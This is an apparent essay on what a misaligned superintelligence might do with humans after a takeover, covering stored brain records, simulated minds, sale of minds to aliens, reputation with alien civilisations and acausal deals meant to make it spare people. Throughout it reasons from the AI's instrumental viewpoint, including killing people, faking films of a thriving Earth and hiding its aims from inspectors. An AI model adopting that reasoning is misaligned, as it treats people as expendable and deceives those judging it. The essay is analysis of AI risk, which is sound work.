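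Human brains would become less valuable to the AI as it answered its questions about them. Yudkowsky and Soares give a deliberately silly example of how an AI divides its efforts between exploring and using what it has found. An AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might spend a million years and a galaxy trying every plausible recipe once. When it no longer expects any noticeable improvement, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats only that until the end of time.

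An AI that studied people would likewise stop when it no longer expected to learn anything worth the effort. People debating the question online have suggested that this might take anywhere from one human generation to billions of years. Neither figure is based on measurement, and much depends on what the AI wants to know. An AI that studied people to predict how other minds would behave, for example, might take a long time to run out of questions. The cheesecake example also shows how much an AI might explore before it stopped, and an AI willing to use up a galaxy exploring recipes could easily store a few hundred tonnes of records.

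Once the AI finished its research, living people would be in much more danger than records. People would still need a habitat, which would give the AI a continuing reason to stop maintaining it. Records would take so few resources to store that even a remote chance of a new question could justify keeping them, and the AI might never bother to delete them.

### Fascination and historical interest

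Many people hope that an AI would simply find humans interesting. Turchin mentions the artist George Widener, who makes complex pictures out of digits and believes that only future AIs will be able to solve them. Widener hopes these AIs will then want to keep people alive for entertainment.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this hope in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*. They expect that a superintelligence could learn about the world without feeling fascination, just as chess programs win without the dedication that drives human players. If it did want interesting things for their own sake, it could use the matter and energy needed to keep humans to build minds that interested it more. They add that an AI that found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible would probably do horrible things with them.

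This is a convincing answer to the idea that an AI would keep humanity going because people are good company, but it is less convincing against the idea that an AI would store brains as information. An AI that built more interesting minds could also keep a few hundred tonnes of human records, and it could not learn from the designed minds what had happened on Earth. An AI with no use for those facts would have little reason to make even that small effort.

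Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI would care specifically about its history and keep humans alive for that reason, but they accept that it might keep relics, such as people's brains preserved "in amber" or a file describing how their atoms used to be arranged. They don't consider that a great outcome for those people. They also mention more exotic possibilities in which the AI occasionally runs emulations of humans in a controlled setting, and they expect most of these to end unhappily.

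## Simulating humans to predict other minds

A stored brain holds a person's memories, but to find out what the person would do in a new situation, an AI has to run an emulation of them or a simpler model that behaves in the same way. An indifferent AI might want to do this while people can still oppose it, so that it can anticipate their actions. Later, it might simulate histories like Earth's to estimate what other civilisations and their AIs are like, and might simulate its own origin to judge whether it is itself inside a simulation. In each case the AI wants only a prediction, so it has a reason to run human minds only if nothing simpler would predict well enough.

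### Bostrom's test subjects

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulated humans to learn about human psychology and society. It exposes them to stimuli and studies how they react. Once it has nothing more to learn, it destroys them, as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. Bostrom calls this *mind crime*, meaning harm to sentient minds inside an AI's own computations.

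Most dangers from AI involve its effects on the outside world, but an AI could commit mind crime on a computer with no outside connection, and nobody else might ever know. *On mindcrime* (Thomas, 2017) adds that an AI running on electronics could inflict such harm far faster than people could.

The simulated people would have experiences only if computation can produce them. Bostrom's earlier paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* calls this assumption *substrate-independence*, which means that a mind can run on silicon chips as well as on neurons if the chips carry out the right processes. The AI would have the same reason to run the simulations if the assumption were false, because it only wants to know how people behave, and the simulated people would still behave like people even if they felt nothing.

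An AI could also commit mind crime without intending to create anyone. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that this would happen if the best way to predict a human were a model detailed enough to be a person. It could also happen if the AI modelled whole civilisations, such as aliens that might be simulating it. The entry adds that a model of a human could be a different person from that human.

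### Predicting people who can still resist

An AI that people could still stop needs to predict how they will react to it. It might want to know whether engineers would notice missing computing power, or whether a government would really switch off its own data centres. A wrong guess could ruin its plans, so it would have a strong reason to make its predictions accurate.

But emulations would also be hardest to make at this stage. To emulate a particular general or engineer, the AI would have to scan that person's brain, and it would have few machines to spare for the scan or for running the emulation. It might be able to build a generic human emulation from donated brains, but that would reveal little about how a particular official would decide.

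Once the AI had won, it could scan anyone it liked, but it would no longer have this reason to. If nobody could stop it, none of its choices would depend on how people would respond, so it would have no use for predicting them. If it kept living people under guard, it could watch them instead. Simulations left over from the struggle would use computing power for no benefit, so the AI would probably shut them down.

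### Estimating what other civilisations are like

An AI that expands through space might eventually meet other AIs, but it would know of only one species that had ever built one. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, suggests that a superintelligence could make up for this lack of examples by running vast numbers of simulations of evolution on various kinds of planets. Most of the minds in these simulations might be wild animals that die soon after birth. He also expects that AIs in conflict might simulate many possible futures with an improved form of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to try out many possible continuations from a position.

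In *Why Now?*, Jaan Tallinn (2012), an investor who helped launch Skype, explains more fully how the search might work. He assumes that superintelligences will want to find and talk to one another. Light is slow by their standards, and many of them will be too far apart ever to exchange signals. But if everything a superintelligence does is the result of a computation, an accurate simulation of it would give the same answers as the original, so an AI could talk to the simulation instead.

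The AI would not know which superintelligences exist, so it would have to simulate many possible ones. Many would share most of their history, and the AI would save computation by simulating the shared part once. After running one history up to the creation of a superintelligence, it would go back a step, change something and run forward again. Then it would go back two steps, and so on.

Suppose a shared starting period is followed by ten more periods, and history can go two ways at the start of each of the ten. This gives 1,024 possible histories. Running every one from the beginning would take 11,264 periods of simulation, but running the shared parts only once would take 2,047. Half of those 2,047 are in the last period before the superintelligence appears, and three quarters are in the last two. So the AI would simulate early history only a few times, but the years just before the superintelligence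 appears many times. Tallinn offers this only as a hypothesis for why people might find themselves living at such an unusual time.

*Our Reality*, a post arguing that we probably live in such a simulation, gives an indifferent AI more practical motives. Knowing what sort of rivals to expect could help the AI decide how much to spend on weapons, and inferring their values might let it avoid wars or begin to trade before they met. The post argues that the AI would simulate living species because there are far fewer kinds of evolved mind than possible kinds of superintelligence. Simulating a superintelligence could also be dangerous, and others might take it as a hostile act. The AI would therefore run each simulated history only until it could tell what sort of superintelligence was coming.

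The post also suggests that the AI would most often simulate the histories of early civilisations and reckless species. Early civilisations' AIs would have had time to occupy more space, and the AIs that reckless species build by accident would vary more than AIs that share their makers' goals. One commenter replied that AIs with their makers' goals may expand too, so the AI would need an accurate picture of both kinds. It could get one by running more histories of reckless species and then correcting for their overrepresentation.

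Learning a rival's aims could be worth a very large effort. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a rival, and expects that knowing the rival's aims would save it 1% of its resources. It should then be willing to use up to a hundred-thousandth of all the resources within its reach to learn those aims. Ord counts about 20 billion reachable galaxies, so that share would be about 200,000 galaxies.

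*Our Reality* lists several reasons why the AI might not simulate humans to predict other minds. It might calculate that intelligent life is too rare for it ever to meet any. Game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to one another, whatever species built them. Or the AI might be able to estimate the range of rivals directly, without simulating any history. This last possibility is the most damaging to the argument for simulation, because it applies even if the AI is certain to meet others.

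### Replaying its own origin

A young AI that has just taken over might wonder whether the world it controls is real. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) expects it to ask who would want to simulate Earth just as AI was about to take over. Possible simulators include other misaligned AIs and humanity's descendants, who might run the simulation to influence AIs like it. Bostrom briefly discusses this kind of situation in *Superintelligence* and calls it *anthropic capture*. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation could start to act as it believes the simulators want.

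The AI could estimate its chances using the reasoning of Bostrom's simulation argument. Let *f* be the share of civilisations reaching this stage that go on to run simulations of it, and let *n* be the average number of simulated AIs in the same position that each of them creates. For every real AI in this position there are then *fn* simulated ones, so the share in simulations is

*fn* ÷ (1 + *fn*).

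If one civilisation in a thousand creates a million simulated AIs, 1,000 out of every 1,001 AIs in this position are in simulations. If it creates only ten, fewer than one in a hundred are. The AI could replay histories like its own to estimate how often they produce someone with the means and motive to run such simulations.

The results would be hard to trust. If the AI is in a simulation, the simulators could show it any result they liked. Its own decision would also affect the answer. If AIs like it tend to run millions of replays, *n* is large, and it should become more confident that it is in one of them.

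The AI might also lose interest in the question. Matolcsi expects it to become more confident that it is real as it expands, because simulators would be less likely to compute such a large world for it. One commenter on *Our Reality* doubts that an agent should count its copies at all. On this view, an agent should ask which possible worlds its decisions will affect, and having more copies in one world does not make that world more likely. An AI that reasoned this way would have little use for the replays.

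### Does good prediction need a mind?

Tallinn says that even a superintelligence might have to run simulations to predict and plan. But he notes that nobody has to follow individual atoms to predict a billiard ball, because Newton's laws summarise what the atoms do. He thinks the same is probably true of atoms in the brain. It may also be possible to predict a person's behaviour from their circumstances without simulating most of what happens in their brain. A commenter on *Our Reality* pointed out that engineers simulate cars and aeroplanes without simulating their molecules.

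Researchers have begun to test how well such shortcuts work. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychological experiments. They gathered the results of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out every trial in plain English. They then trained Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model from Meta, to predict the choices. The training took about five days on one graphics processor and increased the model's parameter count by only 0.15%.

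The team tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had left out of its training. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 56% for Llama without the extra training and about 57% for the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks. These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic scores. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than the original Llama on logic problems, which the team had deliberately left out of the extra training.

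Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. They retested it on four of its best tasks, either removing the instructions or replacing them with an order to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two it did so even when given only the list of choices. Liu and Ding suspect that it relies on patterns such as how often people repeat their last answer. But it did best with the full text, and they do not reject the general approach. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes an outside researcher who thought their work was enough to shift the burden of proof, and notes that they did not address Centaur's success in new situations.

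Other critics accept many of the predictions but deny that Centaur resembles a human mind. O'Grady (2025), writing in *Science*, reports complaints that Centaur can recall too many digits and respond faster than any human. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour is evidence of thinking like them. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition".

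A model that predicts people's behavior without reproducing human thought has a serious fault if the aim is to explain how people think. An AI that wanted only predictions could still use such a model, since its predictions could be fairly good. The greater concern for the AI would be that statistical patterns might fail in very unfamiliar situations, such as people resisting an AI takeover.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used what people said about themselves to try to predict their individual answers to other questions. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave this material to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to answer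 as each person would. They then compared its answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with the person's own.

| How the researchers predicted a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer among all participants | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
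| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with the same material, trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Articles about an earlier version of the study often give its accuracy as 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is relative to people's own consistency over two weeks. On the same scale, the 72.8% in the table becomes about 92%, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75%. If an emulation made from a two-week-old scan predicted a person's answers about as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier, it would be roughly seven percentage points more accurate than a simulation based on the interview and surveys.

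Interviews did not help predict people's choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than guessing the average choice every time (0.28). People's own choices differed by only 0.21 when they repeated the games. The language model overestimated how far people would act rationally to earn more. An AI that made this mistake about its opponents could badly misjudge who would make sacrifices to stop it.

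Simulations based on interviews may also predict the opinions of a group better than those of its individual members. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about their jobs and built a simulation of each one to judge ideas for new AI products. Together the simulations gave about the right spread of opinions, but they did not reproduce the views of the individual workers they were based on.

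None of these systems used a brain scan, so an AI could predict much of what people say and choose in ordinary settings without emulating anyone. The experiments don't show whether the language models have experiences. If they do, an AI that used them might still commit mind crime, but its victims would not be copies of the people it was predicting.

### From individuals to whole societies

To work out what kind of AI a civilisation would build, an AI would have to predict how millions of people influence one another over decades. Some models already predict the opinions of large groups at one moment. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. It gets the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model that uses only demographic details. The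 improvement is modest on questions held back for testing, where about 4.5% of the system's answers would have to change to match the real totals, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model and 5.6% for using the national result.

Simulated people can also interact. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes Smallville, a small simulated town whose designers checked whether its inhabitants spread news, formed relationships and coordinated. They also asked 100 people to compare the characters' interview answers, but this measured how believable the characters were, and believable characters could still be inaccurate. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists more recent projects, including a study of universal basic income in a simulated society of more than 10,000 agents.

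Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict individuals well and still misrepresent the population. Even with data from interviews and surveys, their simulated people were too alike, and their attitudes were too closely linked. Experiments on them typically produced effects about five times too large. Such errors could grow over a simulated decade, because each decision would change the situation in which people made the next one.

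An AI also couldn't rely on a model trained on human behaviour to predict other species. In one test, Centaur, which is such a model, predicted the choices of human players with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial player with only 35%. Before the AI met any aliens, it would have no records of their behaviour to train on. The best argument for detailed simulation is that the AI could still start from physics and biology and see what evolved.

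The AI might need only a few detailed simulations, to check the simpler models it used for all the other simulations. It needs to know how often each outcome occurs, and doesn't have to predict any one history correctly. If small accidents decide how a civilisation turns out, even a very detailed simulation might get that civilisation wrong, but a crude model could still get the proportions right if its errors cancelled out.

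### How many minds, for how long, and whose

The three purposes would lead an AI to run quite different groups of people.

| Purpose | How many minds | For how long | Anyone who lived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting opponents | Few, or none if simpler models work | Until the AI is secure | Yes, if it emulates the opponents themselves |
| Estimating other civilisations | None, millions or trillions, depending on the detail | Until more runs would change its estimates very little | Mostly not |
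| Judging whether it is in a simulation | Probably fewer, since it may soon lose interest | Mostly while the AI is young | Perhaps its makers, along with altered versions of them |

The number of simulated minds for other civilisations varies so much because it depends on how many people the AI has to simulate in detail in each history. The AI would need about 9,600 independent histories to estimate what share of civilisations build AIs that would attack it, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If each history contains 8.2 billion detailed human-like minds, the AI would run about 79 trillion. If it simulates in detail only the thousand people closest to each AI project, it would run fewer than 10 million. If simpler models are good enough for everyone, it would run no detailed minds. Histories that branch from a shared past, as in Tallinn's scheme, are not independent, so the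 AI would need more of them.

One run would probably cover decades at most, if the AI started it shortly before the creation of a superintelligence. *Our Reality* predicts that a run would end once its people had either lost control to a superintelligence or made sure they would never build one. Those decades could pass quickly for anyone outside the simulation. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that a population of digital minds could change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as humans would in centuries. The whole project could last much longer than any run, but the AI would gain less and less from each additional run, because halving the margin of error would take four times as many runs.

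Few of these people would be copies of real people. Humanity is only one of the species that might build an AI, and the AI could learn more about the others by varying the species and its history than by simulating the same humans repeatedly. Records of real people would be most useful for checking its methods, because Earth is the one place where it knows what happened. It could start a simulation from the stored minds of people alive in some past year and see whether the simulated world developed as the real one did. This test would require only records, perhaps only those of the people who most influenced events.

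## Keeping human minds for trade with alien civilisations

An AI with no use for human minds could still keep them to sell. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI to kill everyone, call this the most plausible way they know for humanity to go on living after an AI takeover. In their scenario, the AI keeps records of the people of Earth and sends out probes to harvest every star it can reach. Far away, the probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy ending, though the digital humans could debate whether it was technically true that "everyone died".

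Economists would recognise selling human minds to aliens as ordinary trade. Writers on AI call it *causal trade*, an exchange between parties who can meet or communicate. But humans would be the goods, with no say in the price or the buyer. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want a human zoo, then suggested that there may be many aliens, so some might care about humans even if most do not.

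### The price a buyer would have to pay

Let *p* be the chance that the AI meets a willing buyer, *v* the price, and *c* the cost of scanning people and storing the records. Both *v* and *c* are shares of everything the AI will ever own. The AI should make the records if

*pv* > *c*.

Storage takes very little material, so *c* consists mainly of the delay while the AI collects and preserves brains. With no competitors, an AI would lose about a trillionth of its resources by starting its expansion two days late. It would lose more if aliens were expanding towards it, because they would take some of the space it failed to reach in time. If the two sides expand at the same speed and would meet after *T* years, an AI that starts *d* years late loses a fraction of its territory equal to roughly

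3*d* ÷ 2*T*.

If the AI meets aliens in 500 million years, a three-hour delay would lose it about a trillionth of the time until then. The table uses a trillionth for *c*, which seems generous if the AI preserves the brains quickly and scans them later.

| Chance of meeting another civilisation | Chance that one of them wants the records | Lowest worthwhile price, as a share of the AI's resources | The same share of humanity's resources, per year |
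|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1 part in 100 billion | $1,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 part in a billion | $100,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 part in a million | $100 million |

The last column relies on Christiano's figure of about $100 a year for a trillionth of humanity's resources, which makes the third price about $100 million a year. People spend far more than that on museums, so even this price might not deter an interested buyer as rich as the AI. But it is still enormous in absolute terms. An AI that owned a million galaxies would be asking for a whole galaxy, which the buyer could use in many other ways.

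The AI might also get little in return for the records. It would already have made and stored them by the time a buyer arrived, so it would gain from accepting almost any offer. Each buyer could then copy the records and undercut the AI by reselling them. An AI that foresaw this would make and store the records only if it expected even a poor offer to make up for the resources used.

Impatience would weaken the motive much more than haggling would. An AI that discounted the future by only a millionth of one per cent a year would value a payment 500 million years away at less than 1% of its full amount. So only an extremely patient AI could have this motive.

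### Whether there is anyone to meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when an expanding civilisation would meet another. It starts from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. Many biologists and astronomers suspect that life had to get through several very unlikely steps before it could produce a civilisation. If there were *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all rises with the available time to the power *n*. With six steps, the paper's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most civilisations should appear far in the future.

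Hanson and his co-authors explain this by arguing that civilisations have a limited time in which to arise. If some civilisations expand quickly and fill the universe, later ones have no empty space to arise in, so anyone who finds the sky empty must have appeared early. Their model has three parameters. They estimate the first, the number of hard steps, from the history of life on Earth. They estimate the second, the rate at which expanding civilisations appear, by assuming that humanity arose at a typical time for such civilisations. They estimate the third, the speed of expansion, from the fact that astronomers see no alien territory, which would be hard to explain if aliens spread slowly. Aliens that travel at more than about half the speed of light arrive soon after the light that would reveal them, so few observers have time to see them coming.

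On these assumptions, expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and one that started from Earth could meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In a scenario with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, a quarter of civilisations meet a neighbour within about 490 million years and three quarters within 2.2 billion. Each eventually holds between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach of Earth, so an AI with such neighbours would end up with well under 1% of what it could otherwise have taken, and potential trading partners would hold the rest.

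*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives reasons to doubt that there are any alien civilisations to trade with. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that alien civilisations are common and the lack of any sign of them. That expectation often comes from the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable civilisations our galaxy contains by multiplying seven factors, such as the share of suitable planets that develop life. People usually put in a single best guess for each factor, and the paper shows how badly this can mislead with a simplified example that has nine factors. If each factor is set to 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars has an average of 100 civilisations and almost no chance of having none. But if each factor could equally well lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the chance that the galaxy is empty is about 21%.

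The real uncertainty is much wider, because nobody knows how easily life starts. Sandberg and his co-authors treat the rate at which it does as uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. After taking into account that nobody has found any aliens, they estimate a 53% to 99.6% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, and a 39% to 85% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The low figures rely only on the lack of any sign of aliens around nearby stars, and the high ones on the absence of any alien settlement in our part of the galaxy.

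The two papers agree that the Milky Way is probably empty. Hanson and colleagues calculate that quiet civilisations would have to outnumber expanding ones by more than ten thousand to one for even one other civilisation ever to have existed here. The papers disagree about more distant galaxies. Hanson's team infers from how early humanity appeared that other civilisations must be filling them, but the inference fails if small, long-lived stars cannot support advanced life. The team replies that such stars would be ruled out only if advanced life had to follow a path much like Earth's, and that many planets seem to be ocean worlds, where most of the supposed obstacles would hardly matter.

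Even the most pessimistic of Sandberg and colleagues' figures leaves the AI some chance of finding a buyer. The observable universe has a radius of about 46.5 billion light years, and an AI from Earth could reach places up to 16.5 billion light years away. Aliens expanding towards it could cover the same distance, so the two could meet if they started up to 33 billion light years apart. A sphere of that radius fills about 36% of the observable universe. If there is a 15% chance of exactly one other civilisation, placed at random, the chance of a meeting is about 5%, or about 0.7% if the aliens do not expand. Civilisations that have not yet appeared would raise both figures.

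Newer papers change this picture less than their titles suggest. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) treats the evolution of life on other planets as a random process and finds that, even on generous assumptions, signals from another civilisation would probably not have reached Earth during its space age. But people have been listening for only about 60 years, and an AI could wait for billions of years. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without changing anything astronomers would notice. If so, we could not infer from an empty-looking sky how fast aliens travel. But in Hanson's model, slower civilisations take just as long to meet, although they start closer together and end up with fewer galaxies.

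An AI's laboratory experiments might eventually show that life almost never begins. It would then have no reason to keep records of human minds to sell to alien civilisations. But in the first months after a takeover, probably long before it had those results, it would have to decide whether to preserve people's brains.

### Who would want these humans

An alien buyer would have to want the people of Earth more than anything else it could get for the same payment. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research doubts that many would, because a kind alien could instead make a trillion happy beings of its own. It would pay for humans only if their absence saddened it and no number of other happy beings could make up for that. This objection is serious because emulating a human would presumably take about as much computing as running some other happy mind, so an alien that only wanted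 as much happiness as possible would never pay extra for the record of human minds.

But common-sense morality gives special weight to people who are already alive, as another commenter pointed out on *But why would the AI kill us?*. An alien with similar views might see a stored person as a disaster victim still waiting for rescue. The commenter doubted that such views would survive careful reflection, and an alien civilisation might have had millions of years to reflect.

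An alien might also value humans because nobody designed them. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* considers the reverse case, in which humanity chooses between meeting aliens and designing a new species. Evolved aliens would be "whoever evolution happened to spit out" rather than the best possible companions, but the essay allows that a designed species might lack something. Collectors similarly pay more for a fossil than for a perfect cast.

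Scientific demand seems more dependable, because the buyer would not have to care about humans. An alien AI could use human records to check its simulations of other civilisations. The AI from Earth would have the same use for records of the alien AI's makers, so the two could exchange records. However, a scientific buyer might need only a sample. The seller might also hold back the records of the engineers who built it, in case their memories revealed its weaknesses.

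Greenblatt accepts that most powerful beings may have better uses for their resources, but he argues that a tiny fraction of them could be enough customers for the AI. He thinks it very likely that some care about things like human survival, even if most species fail to align their AIs. If each civilisation held 30 million galaxies, more than 600 civilisations would fit within Ord's reachable region. If only one civilisation in a thousand wanted to rescue lost species, there would then be about an even chance that the region contained at least one. The AI could reach distant buyers by transmitting the records or by selling through its neighbours.

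That calculation treats each civilisation's tastes as independent. If nearly every species loses control of its AI for the same reasons, hundreds of civilisations might all be uninterested in human minds.

Buyers who wanted real people would also have to check that the AI had not invented them. They could test whether the memories agreed, since real people remember many of the same places and events. Two sisters and their neighbour, for example, might all remember the same kitchen. To forge billions of memories that agreed this well, the AI would probably have to simulate much of human history in detail, which would take far more computing than storing the originals. An honest AI could therefore supply minds with less computing than a forger, provided that buyers checked.

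### Sparing people to reassure strangers

An AI that expected to meet aliens might keep humans alive in case the aliens judged it by how it had treated its makers. Neither side would know much about the other in advance, but the aliens might learn this part of the AI's history. If the AI had killed its makers as soon as it could, the aliens might expect the same treatment once they became weak. They could refuse to form alliances or share resources with it, and an alien AI loyal to its own makers might punish it.

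The AI could protect people as insurance against conflict with alien civilisations while giving up very little territory. If it delayed its expansion by a month to do so, and would meet its neighbours in 500 million years, it would lose about one part in 4 billion of its territory, which is about 15 times the loss with no neighbours. If a better reputation reduced the chance of a war by one in a million, and the war would take 1% of the AI's territory, the expected gain would be about 40 times the loss from the delay. This calculation assumes that the neighbours find out how the AI behaved. Arguments about agents who never make contact rest on different decision theories.

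But if sparing people takes almost none of an AI's resources, a ruthless AI could do it too. A signal separates restrained agents from ruthless ones only if the ruthless ones would not bother to send it. A billionaire who gives away a few dollars proves very little about his character. An AI would make a stronger impression if it gave humans a large territory and let them run it. Merely keeping them alive might not persuade aliens to trade with it, although killing them could put aliens off.

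Aliens might not care whether the AI had preserved humanity, or might care too little for it to affect their dealings with the AI. Australia, for example, has opposed Japanese whaling for decades and remains one of Japan's closest partners. Aliens might even mistake the AI's restraint towards humans for weakness and attack. Surviving humans could also side with the aliens against the AI.

### Evidence that strangers could trust

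Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that AIs may have better ways to establish trust than sparing their makers. AIs might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. If any of this works, the survival of humans would add little to what aliens already knew about whether an AI could be trusted. Two AIs could also discover that neither cared about its makers, in which case neither would think better of the other for sparing them.

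However, an AI that opened its mind to a stranger would expose its plans and weak points. The stranger might be more advanced and able to display an honest-looking mind while hiding its real aims. *How could AIs see each other's source code?* asks how a running system could prove what code it is running now, let alone what it will run later. One proposed answer is to attach instruments to the processor and read out its memory. This requires physical access, which two wary AIs might refuse, and it covers only the machines the inspector sees. The AI could show surviving humans as evidence without exposing its own mind.

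These difficulties give reputation some role, though perhaps not for long. Two sides could jointly build a third AI without either revealing everything, and neighbours would have millions of years to work out safe ways of inspecting one another.

Aliens would also find it hard to tell whether humans were doing well. An AI could drug people to make them look happy, alter their brains, or kill them and broadcast convincing films of a thriving Earth. Making films would take less effort than keeping people healthy for hundreds of millions of years. Aliens who knew this would ignore the films, so an AI that really did look after people would get no credit for it and might decide it was not worth the trouble.

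A well-behaved AI could invite inspectors and keep durable records that would be hard to forge. This helps only if inspectors can see people for themselves, and Earth might be hundreds of millions of light years from the border. The AI could instead bring a human population along with its expanding frontier, but inspectors would see only the people it had chosen to show them. A large enough telescope might let aliens check whether the AI had darkened the Sun, since the light from that period would reach them at about the same time as the AI's probes, but it couldn't show whether people in an underground shelter were content. The AI would therefore have more reason to leave the solar system looking intact than to treat people well.

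### What the AI would keep, and for whom

The AI needs only records of human minds to make a sale, so it could scan and then kill every living human without losing anything a buyer of records would pay for. It would keep everyone's record if it hoped for buyers who cared about individuals, and perhaps only a few million if it expected the buyers to be scientists.

To protect its reputation, the AI might have to keep living people in good condition, or at least good enough to satisfy an inspector. Some aliens might accept a population of emulations instead. Once the AI had settled its borders and its neighbours trusted it for other reasons, it would have no one left to impress and could stop looking after the people, whereas it could keep unsold records in storage until another buyer came along.

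The AI would not care what happened to the people after a sale. A compassionate buyer might give them a small part of its territory to live in, and a curious one might experiment on them. Because the records can be copied, the same person could end up with both buyers. A compassionate buyer could not rescue someone just by buying a copy, because the AI would still have the original and could sell it again. The buyer would have to buy every copy, get the AI to promise never to make more, and find a way to check that it kept the promise.

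## Payment from civilisations the AI will never meet

An AI can sell human minds only to aliens it meets, and it may never meet any. It might still spare humans in the hope of a reward from civilisations too far away to contact. This would be *acausal trade*, in which parties cooperate without ever interacting because each acts on its prediction of what the other would do.

The most likely payers are people who faced the same danger and escaped it. If the universe is big enough, it contains civilisations much like ours that kept control of their AIs. They might also exist in other branches of reality, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. On that view, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate branch that cannot communicate with the others.

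### Cooperating without contact

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two parties does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Suppose two AIs are so far apart that no signal can pass between them, and each has a spare star. Each can use its star for its own project, which gains it 1 unit of value, or for the other's project, which gains the other 3 units. If both keep their stars, each gets 1 unit. If both give, each gets 3. If only one gives, it gets nothing and the other gets 4.

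The best choice depends on how the AI makes decisions:

- Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. The AI keeps its star, because it cannot affect the other AI and is 1 unit better off either way.
- Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken, given everything that action suggests about the rest of the world. If the other AI thinks in the same way, giving is good news about what the other will do.
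- Under *functional decision theory*, an agent chooses as if it were settling the result of its decision procedure everywhere that someone runs or predicts that procedure. If both AIs use the same procedure, both give.

The two AIs need not be identical. Let *q* be the chance that the other AI makes the same choice. Under evidential decision theory, an AI expects 3*q* units if it gives and 4 − 3*q* if it keeps its star, so it should give if *q* is more than two thirds.

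Such an AI would not be acting out of friendliness. Soares describes a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An AI that follows functional decision theory would normally defect against the rock, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the AI does. People who want something from an AI must therefore make their behaviour depend on whether it delivers.

A civilisation that kept control of its AI would have plenty of planets, and might want people to survive in places where an AI took control. That AI controls the Earth and wants more of whatever it values, such as paperclips. Neither can send the other anything, but each can do what the other wants in its own part of reality.

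### Matolcsi's proposal

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 on SL4, an early online forum about superintelligence. In discussing *anthropic capture*, Bostrom suggested that a line in the sand might restrain an AI that feared it was in a simulation more than a steel door would, even if the simulators did not exist. Matolcsi specifies who the simulators would be, what they would want and what they would offer the AI.

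He supposes that humanity, or a species like it, builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, then settles a large part of the universe. The civilisation uses a small share of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. Each simulation must be good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over the world. If computers could not run such simulations, the civilisation could let life evolve on real planets under an artificial sky and watch it with tiny robots.

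In some of these worlds, a misaligned AI takes over. To earn a reward, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it makes itself much smarter or tests whether its world is real. If it follows these rules, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, they stop it, and the most it can get is a computer to run on.

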